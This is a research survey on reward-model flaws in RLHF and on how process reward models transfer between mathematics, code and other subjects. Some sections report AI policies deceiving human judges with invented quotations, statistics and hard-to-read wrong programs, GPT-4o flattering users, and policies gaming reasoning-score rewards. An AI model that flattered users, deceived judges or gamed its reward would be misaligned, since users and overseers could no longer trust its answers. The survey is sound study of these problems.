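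Agreement is a fault only if the user is wrong or the claim is doubtful. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorted users' claims by validity before measuring what judges preferred. It used three datasets of human choices: HH-RLHF, which includes the data Sharma and colleagues studied; votes from Chatbot Arena; and Community Alignment, with annotators from five countries. A language model graded how much each answer agreed with the user. The table gives, in percentage points, the share of pairs in which judges preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

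| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and mostly appropriate. This conclusion fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment better than Chatbot Arena, where the largest figure in the table is for users who were wrong about a moral or personal matter. The researchers didn't train reward models on these labels, but they suggest that a dataset full of valid claims could teach a reward model to favour agreement in general, even if the judges were right to agree each time.

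### Wrong answers that persuade

Judges also make systematic errors when a wrong answer is hard to check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied whether RLHF teaches a policy to exploit these errors. They trained seven-billion-parameter policies either to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for the choice, or to write a program. For the story task, the reward came from a model trained either on judgements of similar arguments or on Chatbot Arena votes. Programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

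The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training, with a bonus for correct judgements. The judges had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. Training hardly changed how often the policies were right, but the judges approved the policies' answers more often after it and accepted more of the wrong ones.

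| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained policies invented more convincing quotations and statistics to support their wrong choices. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. When policies trained on true correctness were wrong, they misled people much less often.

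Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined this experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious faults. The reward models for the story task weren't given the story, so they had no basis for distinguishing true arguments from false ones. The policy received only the opening, which GPT-4o estimated was too little to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. When the researchers reran the original training with the Chatbot Arena reward, the policy answered about 98% of questions with the same letter.

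They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer policy model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy was close to chance, so the missing text explains most of the difference. They only had the computing budget to rerun this setting, and they didn't repeat the human study. In the programming task, the original code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

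The original experiment is still informative about judges who can't check a claim against its source. They can reward only how convincing an argument sounds, and the resulting arguments misled people who had the story but little time. The experiment provides little evidence that ordinary RLHF has the same effect when judges have the information they need. The researchers measured how the policy behaved and how it affected people, but not how much the original labels favoured persuasive errors.

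### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The update also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI published two accounts of the cause.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy of a GPT‑4o update to focusing too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable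 answers.

An example with invented numbers shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the user ratings score the flattering one 1.5 points above the frank one. If the ratings have 20% of the total weight, the frank answer wins by 0.5. If they have 50%, it loses by 0.25. The flattering answer wins whenever the ratings have more than 40% of the weight, even though neither signal has changed.

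OpenAI's usual tests didn't reveal the problem. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, and the model did well on the other automated tests. A small trial with users also went well, but such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and so share their bias. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

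This is the clearest case of the problem in a widely used product, but OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It published no weights, measurements or comparison with a version without the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found some support for that in a test of 14 models, where putting a short user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with no further training.

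### When judges want different things

Labels can mislead a reward model even if no judge makes a mistake. Suppose half the judges choose a brief answer over a detailed one 95% of the time, and the other half choose the detailed one 95% of the time. Each answer is then chosen in 50% of the pooled comparisons, so the reward model learns to score them equally, even though every judge strongly prefers one of them.

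Pooling judges' comparisons can also hide how much a choice matters to a minority. Suppose a user asks for a cake recipe, and 70% of judges slightly prefer one with nuts, by a gap of 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, which means they choose it 73% of the time. The other 30% are allergic and prefer one without nuts by a gap of 10. The recipe with nuts then wins about 51% of comparisons (0.7 × 73%), so the reward model ranks it first. Averaging the judges' gaps would instead put the recipe without nuts ahead by 2.3. A comparison records only which answer a judge prefers, so once a judge is nearly certain to choose one answer, a stronger preference hardly changes the data.

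Ma and colleagues measured how well reward models predict an individual user's preferences. For each of 2,830 questions, a language model wrote one answer that met a particular user's requirements and one that avoided them. Human annotators rated the first kind above 4.8 out of 5 for meeting the requirements and the second kind below 1.5. The best reward model picked the answer that met the requirements in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the subject. Even this probably overstates how well it predicts individual preferences, because the researchers gave the reward models no information about the user, and the annotators found the second kind of answer slightly less helpful in general.

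Training on such data helped little. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model fine-tuned for the task scored between 58% and 61%, and the best of four methods designed for personal preferences averaged less than 65%. The dataset had only one question per user, which left these methods little to learn from.

The choice of judges and the instructions they receive also affect the pooled score. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured answers that agreed with invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavoured them. Reward models trained on the two groups' judgements would therefore pass on different attitudes to such claims. The groups also compared different answers, which may explain part of the difference.

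### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model begins as a language model, and some of its biases come from that model instead of from the preference labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had reward models score every token in their vocabulary as a one-word reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on one of Google's open Gemma models scored variants of "Love" highest. One built on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

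The pattern held across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. Those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement relatively high, and those built on Gemma did the same for words about relationships. The probabilities that the original language models gave these words differed in the same way, even before instruction training.

To see whether preference data removes the difference, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off without closing. The gap became small only with roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both others after 100,000 pairs. An existing pair of Llama and Gemma reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but the method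 used to train them deliberately preserved features of the base model.

More data can reduce this error but not a bias in the labels. The formula for the learned score assumes unlimited data covering every kind of answer. Where the comparisons contain little information, a reward model keeps more of its base model's attitudes, and few preference datasets include comparisons that require judges to weigh love against freedom. Keeping those attitudes may not be an error at all, since such questions have no correct answer. It is still a problem for developers, because choosing a base model also means choosing an attitude that no judge expressed. Christian and colleagues didn't train policies with these reward models, so the effect on full-length answers remains unmeasured.

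### Attempts to correct the errors

Ensembles can't remove a bias that all their members share, so most remedies change the data, the scores or the instructions to the judge. The simplest remedy is to collect better labels. Sharma and colleagues had five people compare each reply that agreed with a misconception against one that corrected it and explained why. People generally favoured the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions, so extra votes from non-experts may not be enough. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking a dataset by type of claim and giving more weight to cases where users need correcting, but they haven't tested whether this produces a better reward model.

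To counter each bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, used GPT-4o to add that feature to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on the result. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with drops of 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. Their scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

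But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had favoured lists about as much as people did, and sycophantic answers less. The feature always appears in the losing answer of the new pairs, which trains a reward model to penalise it, but the aim is usually for the model to give it no more weight than people do. A developer therefore needs to measure the bias before correcting it. The researchers trained no policies, so they didn't show that the corrected reward models lead to better answers.

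Another approach is to estimate the length bonus and subtract it. In the earlier example, removing 0.4 per 100 words restores the true scores of 2.0 and 1.5. The right amount is hard to estimate. If longer answers in the data are also better by 0.2 per 100 words, a calculation based on length alone gives a bonus of 0.6, and subtracting it penalises useful detail. Estimating the bonus from pairs of answers that differ in length but not in content avoids this problem.

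A developer can also change the reward model's instructions. Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation shown to the Claude 2 reward model, then used the reward model to choose among answers from a model told to be sycophantic. The reward model chose truthful answers more often with this request than without it, but did much worse than an ideal judge in both cases. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer that the original reward model chose from 4,096 was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for the ideal judge.

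Rubrics make the criteria explicit, but they can introduce their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write rubrics for 20 apparently desirable values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained two copies of a three-billion-parameter Llama model, one with a rubric that promoted the value and one with a rubric that promoted its opposite.

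For all 20 values, inappropriate agreement was more common when the rubric promoted the value than under the paired rubric, averaging 39.9% against 36.9%. With a neutral judge, the rate was 37.9%. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. For 20 values chosen at random, promoting the value sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. The average difference between the paired rubrics rose from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3.0 after 1,000, and it was still growing when training ended.

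## Reward models trained on mathematics and used on code

Some domains have much better labels than others. Public datasets contain hundreds of thousands of labelled steps from mathematical solutions, but a developer who wants a reward model for half-written programs has few options. Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Lineages Alive*, surveyed the open models available in September 2026 and found that most scored only finished programs. Two scored individual steps, but neither had a declared licence, and one scored the actions of coding agents instead of ordinary code. The researchers therefore tested a process reward model for mathematics on Python. Such a substitute is useful only if a model that judges mathematics well can also judge code well.

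### Transfer of the judge and transfer of the policy

Training on mathematics may help a policy write better programs, and it may help a reward model pick better ones, but evidence of the first effect isn't evidence of the second. If a developer trains a policy on mathematics problems with known answers and then tests it on code, no reward model scores the programs. To test whether a reward model transfers from mathematics to code, a researcher has to keep the programs the same and change only the reward model that chooses among them.

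Policies seem to carry some skill from one domain to another. *When Domains Interact* (2026) describes training a four-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning on one of four domains at a time. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by about 20 points whichever domain it was trained on, but its logic and puzzle scores rose mainly after training in those domains. However, a related Qwen model gained as much on MATH-500 from rewards assigned by coin toss, so a gain on that benchmark needn't reflect anything learned from the other domain.

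*ROSS* (2026) presents a method for retraining a model on selected parts of its own answers. Training on mathematics improved every code and instruction-following score the researchers measured. Training on code lowered one mathematics competition score by 1.8 points and raised two others by 1.6 and 2.7.

One possible reason is that the two domains call for similar reasoning. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) sorted the steps in models' answers by type and compared how often each type occurred, using the Jeffreys divergence, which is the KL divergence summed in both directions. The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and code and 0.69 between code and knowledge-heavy subjects. Two mathematics datasets differed from each other by 0.15 on average, so by this measure code is hardly further from mathematics than one set of mathematics problems is from another. A judge could therefore plausibly transfer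 too, although models may make different mistakes in the two domains even when their steps are similar.

A policy's improvement on code doesn't establish whether a reward model trained on mathematics transfers to code, because many kinds of training produce such improvement. In *Where and What to Reward?*, gains in mathematics and code barely depended on the prompts or the source of reward. Training on chat prompts with a reward model did nearly as well as training on mathematics with a verifier.

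### Choosing among eight programs

*From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of how a reward model trained on mathematics judges code. The researchers built two process reward models on Qwen2.5-72B, a general language model with 72 billion parameters. They trained one on mathematical solutions and the other on programs and the reasoning behind them.

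The mathematics labels came from PRM800K and Math-Shepherd, a dataset with automatic step labels. The researchers had several language models locate the error in each solution and kept only the steps on which all the models agreed. For code, they took problems from three public collections and used language models to write the reasoning and programs and to label the steps.

Another model then wrote eight programs for each test problem, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. These are the percentages of problems solved when the writer was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct:

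| Method | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program, no choice | 81.1 | 72.2 | 14.2 | 49.0 |
| Majority vote of eight | 81.5 | 73.7 | 15.6 | 50.7 |
| Mathematics judge | 86.0 | 77.3 | 22.6 | 54.2 |
| Code judge | 84.2 | 78.6 | 18.7 | 52.3 |

HumanEval+ and MBPP+ contain short Python exercises, LiveCodeBench has contest problems, and BigCodeBench has tasks that use software libraries. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the mathematics judge raised the score by 5.9 points over a single attempt, and the code judge raised it by 4.3. With a 32-billion-parameter version of the same writer, the gains were 4.4 points for the mathematics judge and 3.5 for the code judge. With QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, the judges chose among only four programs, and the gains were 4.0 and 3.6 points, respectively.

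In twelve comparisons (three writers on four benchmarks), the mathematics judge did better in eight, the code judge did better in two (both on MBPP+), and two were ties. Many of the gaps are small, and the published scores have no margins of error. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so the difference between 86.0% and 84.2% is three problems. The results support the claim that the mathematics judge did about as well as the code judge, but they don't establish that it was better.

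Neither judge improved QwQ's results on BigCodeBench. QwQ solved 54.3% of the problems with a single program, 54.2% when the mathematics judge chose the program and 53.1% when the code judge did. The mathematics judge's average lead over a majority vote shrank from 4.7 points when the 7-billion-parameter model wrote the programs to 2.4 with the 32-billion-parameter model and 1.1 with QwQ. The drop with QwQ may be partly because the judge had four programs to choose from instead of eight.

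### Comparing responses by their gradients

Chen and colleagues also tried to find out what the reward models were recognising. For a reference model with output F on a given response, they defined the activation of each weight θᵢ as

activation = |θᵢ × ∂F/∂θᵢ|.

A weight's activation estimates how much setting that weight to zero would change the output. Each response yields a list of activations, one for every weight, and the similarity of two responses is the cosine of the angle between their lists. With only two weights, activations of (1, 3) and (3, 1) give a similarity of (1 × 3 + 3 × 1)/10, or 0.6, and identical lists give 1.

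The researchers applied this to mathematics and code responses by the 32-billion-parameter writer, with and without selection by a reward model:

| Mathematics responses | Code responses | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Unselected | Unselected | 26.75 |
| Selected | Unselected | 29.07 |
| Unselected | Selected | 29.42 |
| Selected | Selected | 30.95 |

Similarity is highest when both sets are selected, which they take as a sign that the reward model rewards similar patterns in both domains. The other rows weaken that reading. Selecting only the mathematics responses raises similarity by 2.32, and selecting only the code responses raises it by 2.67. If the two effects added up, selecting both would raise it by 4.99, but it rose by 4.20. The selected responses therefore don't especially resemble each other, and each selected set is closer to the other domain's responses in general, whether or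 not they were selected.

This could have simpler explanations. Correct answers may be more alike than wrong ones, in which case a perfect checker would produce the same pattern, or the reward models may give higher scores to answers of a typical length. Selecting responses by unit tests, by length or at random would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The paper also shows an example in which responses that reconsider an earlier step score higher. Rewarding reconsideration could work in both domains, but it could also reward responses that only look careful.

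### What the base model already knew

Any ability Chen and colleagues' mathematics judge had to interpret programs must have come from its base model, Qwen2.5-72B, which could already read and write code, since mathematics labels can't have taught it Python. The training may only have taught it to use that ability to produce a score. This transfer would still be useful, but it would depend on the base model, and might not occur with one that was poor at code. The experiment included no untrained judge and no other base model, so it can't show how much the mathematics training contributed.

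Research on a related skill fits this explanation. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training models on mathematics or science questions to judge whether they can solve a problem, then testing them on 722 Python problems. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.36 to 0.64, and a 4-billion-parameter model's rose from 0.41 to 0.63. Science training helped about as much as mathematics training. If the improvement came from a special similarity between mathematics and code, science should have helped less. But these models were judging their own chances of success, which is easier than finding the fault in a particular program.

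Transfer also depends on the form of the reward model. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares two reward models trained on mathematics from the same base model. One output only a score for each step and was trained on all 712,000 labels in PRM800K. The other wrote out its reasoning before each verdict and was trained on 1,000 worked examples of checking, which contained about 8,000 step labels. On a subset of LiveCodeBench, the reasoning model did 4.5 points better with roughly a ninetieth of the labels. Written reasoning can draw on what the base model learned about code, so the result also suggests that much of the useful knowledge was acquired before the mathematics training. However, the reasoning model uses far more computation per verdict, which may account for some of its lead.

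### Whether the mathematics labels were better

The reward model trained on code may have lost to the one trained on mathematics because its labels were poor, rather than because code is a poor subject to learn from. Chen and colleagues describe the agreement filter for their mathematics data, but for code they mention only that a language model labelled the steps. The work on sampled continuations showed that label errors can make a process reward model worse than useless. Chen and colleagues' mathematics results also suggest that label quality matters, since a reward model trained on filtered data beat those trained on PRM800K or Math-Shepherd alone when each learned from 400,000 examples.

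In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much the quality of a reward model's code labels can affect the policy trained with it. They trained one reward model on programs labelled using carefully verified tests and another on programs labelled using machine-generated tests, and used each to train the same policy on the same problems. The policy trained with the first reward model scored 30.8% on the CodeContests benchmark and 16.0% on problems from Codeforces, a contest website. With the second, it scored 28.2% and 11.6%. The Codeforces gap of 4.4 points is larger than any gap between Chen and colleagues' two judges. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but the *CodeScaler* results show that label quality alone could produce gaps as large as those between the judges.

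A fairer comparison would train both reward models on labels with the same error rate and test both on mathematics as well as code. If the code-trained model also did poorly on mathematics, and even on programs like those it was trained on, the mathematics-trained model's success on code would be less impressive.

### Selection is easier than training

Chen and colleagues used their reward models only to choose among finished programs, which gives a policy far less opportunity to exploit the models' errors than reinforcement learning does.

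Zhu and colleagues' results show how different the two uses can be, though none of their reward models learned mainly from mathematics. They compared Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose reward model, with the code specialist AceCodeRM-7B and several sizes of their own code model, CodeScaler. The table gives average scores over four code benchmarks.

| Reward model | Choosing among eight programs | After reinforcement learning |
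|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | 41.2 | 29.3 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| CodeScaler (1.7 billion parameters) | 38.2 | 35.4 |

The three reward models rank in opposite orders in the two columns. The general-purpose model was the best at picking programs and the worst at training a policy. In a longer run on 44,000 problems, training with this model collapsed, as the policy's answers grew rapidly longer and their scores fell.

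The comparison is imperfect because the policy that wrote the eight programs was not the one trained with reinforcement learning, and the best reward model can differ between policies. CodeScaler also had an advantage because the researchers gave a reward of zero to any program that would not parse. With the same rule, the Skywork model's result rose to 32.0, still below that of the smallest CodeScaler. A mathematics judge that does well in best-of-8 could fail in the same way when used to train a coding policy, so it would need to be tested in training first.

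Ahmadi and colleagues relied more heavily on a reward model trained on mathematics. Their system writes 16 programs in parallel, uses the reward model to score them at intervals before they are finished, drops low-scoring ones and copies high-scoring ones. With a gentler rule for dropping programs, at least one of the 16 was correct on 63.4% of HumanEval problems, compared with 59.1% under the standard rule. But when the submitted program was chosen by the confidence of the model that wrote it, accuracy was lower under the gentler rule, at 42.7% compared with 50.0%. The researchers did not run this test without the reward model, so the results don't show whether it was helping. The gentler rule also preserved more correct answers in mathematics, the domain the reward model was trained on.

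### A code reward model that improved at mathematics

Transfer from code to mathematics has given conflicting results. On the RM-Bench test, the eight-billion-parameter CodeScaler scored 79.9% in mathematics, compared with 75.0% for the Skywork model. It also scored higher than Skywork on chat (83.0% against 80.6%) and code (76.9% against 73.6%). Zhu and colleagues call this surprising for a model trained only on code, and conclude that learning to judge code improves judgement in general.

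According to an appendix to the paper, Zhu and colleagues initialised CodeScaler from the same Skywork reward model they compared it with, which had already learned to judge mathematics and chat from general preference data. They then trained it on about 52,600 pairs of programs, plus some pairs in which the losing program solved a different problem. The experiment therefore shows that more training on code can improve a general reward model, but not that a reward model trained only on code can assess mathematics. AceCodeRM-7B, the other code specialist, scored 65.3% on the mathematics questions.

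It's also doubtful that the gain came from anything specific to code. At all three sizes of CodeScaler, the improvement was larger in mathematics than in code. The largest model's score rose by 4.8 points on the benchmark's hard comparisons, in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and by 0.7 on the easy ones. The smallest model's score rose by 7.0 points on the hard comparisons and fell slightly on the easy ones. One explanation is that both programs in a training pair came from the same policy and looked very similar, so the reward model became less sensitive to style. If so, pairs of similar-looking mathematics or history answers might have worked just as well. Zhu and colleagues could have tested this by continuing the Skywork model's training on an equal number of pairs from another domain, but they didn't.

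### Training a model to select

In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge mathematics solutions and another to judge code, then tested both judges on both domains. Each judge reads a problem and up to 16 candidate solutions, reasons about them and names the best. In training, they rewarded the judge whenever it picked a correct solution. Every training question had at least one correct candidate, and no more than half were correct. They also tested the same model before this training, a control that was missing from the 72-billion-parameter experiment.

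The table shows the percentage of problems solved when the judge chose among eight solutions from an untrained copy of the same small model. The mathematics column averages three competitions.

| Judge | Mathematics | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 36.1 | 33.5 |
| Untrained | 37.9 | 34.7 |
| Trained on mathematics | 51.8 | 36.5 |
| Trained on code | 42.6 | 36.8 |
| Perfect | 61.1 | 45.6 |

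On code, the two trained judges' scores were too close to tell apart, since repeated runs varied by up to 0.9 points. On mathematics, the judge trained on mathematics scored much higher. Toshniwal and colleagues conclude that training on mathematics transfers to code but that training on code gives limited improvement in mathematics. They suggest that unit tests are a noisier guide to correctness than checks of mathematical answers, and that judging programs takes a wider range of knowledge.

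Their figures can also be read another way. Compared with the untrained judge, training on code added 4.7 points in mathematics and 2.1 in code, so the "limited" transfer was larger than the gain in code itself. A perfect judge would have added 23.2 points in mathematics and 10.9 in code. Training on code therefore achieved about 20% of the possible gain in each domain, while training on mathematics achieved 60% in mathematics and 16% in code. The code-trained judge seems to have learned little about selection, but what it learned worked about equally well in both domains. The mathematics-trained judge learned much more, but most of it did not transfer to code.

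The pattern is similar when larger models write the candidate solutions. With solutions from a four-billion-parameter model, the code-trained reward model achieved 23% of the possible gain in mathematics and 5% in code. With solutions from an eight-billion-parameter model, the figures were 14% and 8%. The apparent one-way transfer may therefore arise mostly because a reward model this small has difficulty learning to judge code at all from these labels. The tie on LiveCodeBench also calls for caution, because a mathematics-trained reward model can match a code-trained one when both judge code poorly.

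### A code reward in mathematics training

In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went furthest by taking a reward model trained on code and using it in reinforcement learning on mathematics. The reward model judges the reasoning that comes before an answer. Its training pairs came from a larger model, which wrote reasoning about a coding problem and then produced improved and damaged versions of it, for example by removing redundant steps or adding a factual error.

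When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,000 mathematics problems, they combined this judge with a check of the final answer:

reward = format + correctness + (correctness × reasoning score).

Format and correctness are each scored 0 or 1, and reasoning is scored between 0 and 1. The reasoning score is added only if the answer is correct. In the required format, a correct answer therefore gets a reward of 2.8 if its reasoning score is 0.8 and 2.2 if it is 0.2, while a wrong answer gets 1 whatever its reasoning score. In a coding experiment without this restriction, the reasoning score rose almost to its maximum within 50 training steps, while the policy's programs stopped improving.

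The policy averaged 51.5% on three mathematics tests with the reasoning reward and 48.0% without it. Its score on MATH-500 was 83.0% either way. With the reasoning reward, its score rose from 34.2% to 38.2% on Minerva Math, a set of quantitative problems, and from 26.7% to 33.3% on the 2024 AIME competition. The AIME gain is only two problems out of 30, but it accounts for more than half of the gain in the average.

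Even if the gain is real, it shows only a weak form of transfer. The training checked solutions against known answers, and the code judge only ranked those that passed. The reasoning reward also gives the policy something to learn from when every sampled answer is correct, whereas Fan and colleagues' ordinary training gives no signal in that case. It would have been informative to compare the code judge with a random bonus for correct answers, or with a bonus from a reward model trained on mathematics, particularly since random rewards alone have improved this same policy.

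Training on code raised the same reward model's accuracy on the mathematics part of RewardBench from 65.8% to 99.8%. But it reached only 62.6% on 219 pairs of reasoning passages about new coding problems, the task closest to its training. A three-billion-parameter version scored 93.5% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs and 63.6% on its code pairs. A reward model trained on code that does far better on mathematics is probably relying on some easy difference between the benchmark's good and bad answers, such as their style, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that it can follow a mathematical argument.

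### Predicting results in one domain from accuracy in the other

Wen and colleagues' experiment with ten reward models and known shares of wrong labels offers some evidence on whether a reward model that tests well on mathematics will also work well for code. They split RewardBench by category and compared the reward models' accuracy in each category with the performance of optimised policies in each. The table gives the rank correlations for mathematics and code.

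| Accuracy measured on | Policy tested on | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics | Code | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Code | Mathematics | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Under best-of-N, accuracy on mathematics predicted results on code better than accuracy on code predicted results on mathematics. This looks like the asymmetry that Toshniwal and colleagues reported, but the other categories make that interpretation less convincing. Accuracy on safety (0.65), hard chat (0.63) and ordinary chat (0.50) all predicted code results better than accuracy on mathematics did, and accuracy on code was the worst predictor of mathematics results. If judging mathematics and judging code drew on one shared skill, each should have been among the other's best predictors.

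Wen and colleagues trained all ten reward models on the same mixture of public preference data, much of it general conversation and safety, so none specialized in mathematics or code. The correlations therefore show how the damage from bad labels spreads across categories, not whether training on mathematics teaches a model to judge code. Under PPO, accuracy on mathematics hardly predicted even the results on mathematics. The researchers suggest that different types of prompt affect one another when a single policy trains on all of them. With either method, accuracy on code was the best predictor of results on code, so a developer who plans to use a reward model trained on mathematics to judge programs should test it on programs first.

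## Transfer from mathematics and code to other fields

The earliest test on other subjects, like the tests on code, used problems fairly close to mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which introduced the PRM800K dataset, tested its mathematics reward models on 224 questions from recent exams in physics, chemistry and calculus and from two mathematics competitions. The exams came out after the underlying language model's training data was compiled, so that data is unlikely to include them. The process reward model still performed well at choosing among 100 solutions to each question, and the paper concluded that it could tolerate a modest shift in subject. Physics and chemistry exams involve a lot of calculation, though, so this is weak evidence about fields such as law.

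### Mathematics reward models in 14 subjects

In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a much wider test using MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level multiple-choice questions, most with ten options, in 14 subjects. They took up to 150 questions from each subject. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and process reward models trained on mathematics helped choose the final answer.

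They combined the reward models with voting, weighting each solution's vote by the score of its lowest-scoring step. Suppose five solutions give the answers B, B, B, D and D, and their scores are 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7. A majority vote picks B, but the weighted vote picks D, because D's scores total 1.5 and B's total 0.7.

The table shows the accuracy of a plain majority vote and how many points each reward model added. Math-Shepherd, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and LlamaPRM800K were trained only on mathematics. VersaPRM is LlamaPRM800K after further training on all 14 subjects.

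| Subject | Majority vote | Math-Shepherd | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | LlamaPRM800K | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | +1.7 | +4.8 | +3.0 | +6.5 |
| Physics | 58.5 | +3.3 | +2.9 | +2.9 | +6.3 |
| Chemistry | 58.7 | +1.5 | +2.0 | +1.8 | +7.5 |
| Engineering | 51.7 | −0.6 | +1.5 | +0.6 | +3.6 |
| Computer science | 55.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +2.8 |
| Biology | 75.4 | 0.0 | +0.3 | +1.0 | +4.6 |
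| Health | 63.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 | +1.1 | +2.1 |
| Law | 35.9 | +1.3 | +0.4 | +1.0 | +7.9 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +4.3 |
| History | 49.2 | +0.7 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +1.5 |

In law, the best mathematics reward model added 1.3 points and VersaPRM added 7.9, or about two and 11 of the 145 questions. (The *VersaPRM* abstract attributes the 1.3-point gain to Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, but the detailed results list it under Math-Shepherd.) The fairest comparison is with LlamaPRM800K, which is VersaPRM before its extra training and added 1.0 point.

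A majority vote is harder to beat here than it was in code. Voting among eight programs barely improved on a single attempt, whereas on MMLU-Pro it raises this Llama model's accuracy from about 50% to 57%. A mathematics reward model could therefore have some ability to judge law and still add nothing to the vote. A reward model that gives every solution a similar score also does little harm in weighted voting, because the majority's answer still wins. With best-of-N, which relies on the reward model alone, the publicly available mathematics reward models failed to beat a majority vote outside mathematics, even in the group of subjects that includes physics and chemistry. VersaPRM beat the majority vote in every group.

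### Labels made with an answer key

Zeng and colleagues trained VersaPRM on labels from a language model. They took 5,750 other MMLU-Pro questions, at most 500 per subject, and had the small Llama model write 16 solutions to each. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then read each solution alongside the correct answer and looked for the first bad step. Its instructions defined a step as bad if it was wrong, irrelevant or hard to verify, or if it led nowhere. The researchers labelled the first bad step negative and the steps before it positive, and discarded the steps after it. The labelling model found no bad step in 36,935 of the 84,098 solutions that remained after filtering.

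The researchers checked 90 of these solutions by hand. They agreed with 83% of the verdicts that a solution was sound and 70% of the verdicts that it contained a bad step, which suggests that about a quarter of the solutions have a wrong label. When they removed the correct answer and the definitions from the instructions, agreement fell to 7% and 62%. The method therefore seems to need questions with known answers, although the test doesn't separate the effect of removing the answers from the effect of removing the definitions.

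To test whether VersaPRM had only learned the style of MMLU-Pro questions, the researchers trained one copy of LlamaPRM800K on just the mathematics part of the new data and another on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. Both saw the same format, but the copy trained on mixed subjects did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it. Another version, trained from the ordinary Llama model without the earlier mathematics training, did worse than VersaPRM in mathematics but about equally well elsewhere. The earlier mathematics labels therefore apparently added little in other fields once the reward model had labels from those fields.

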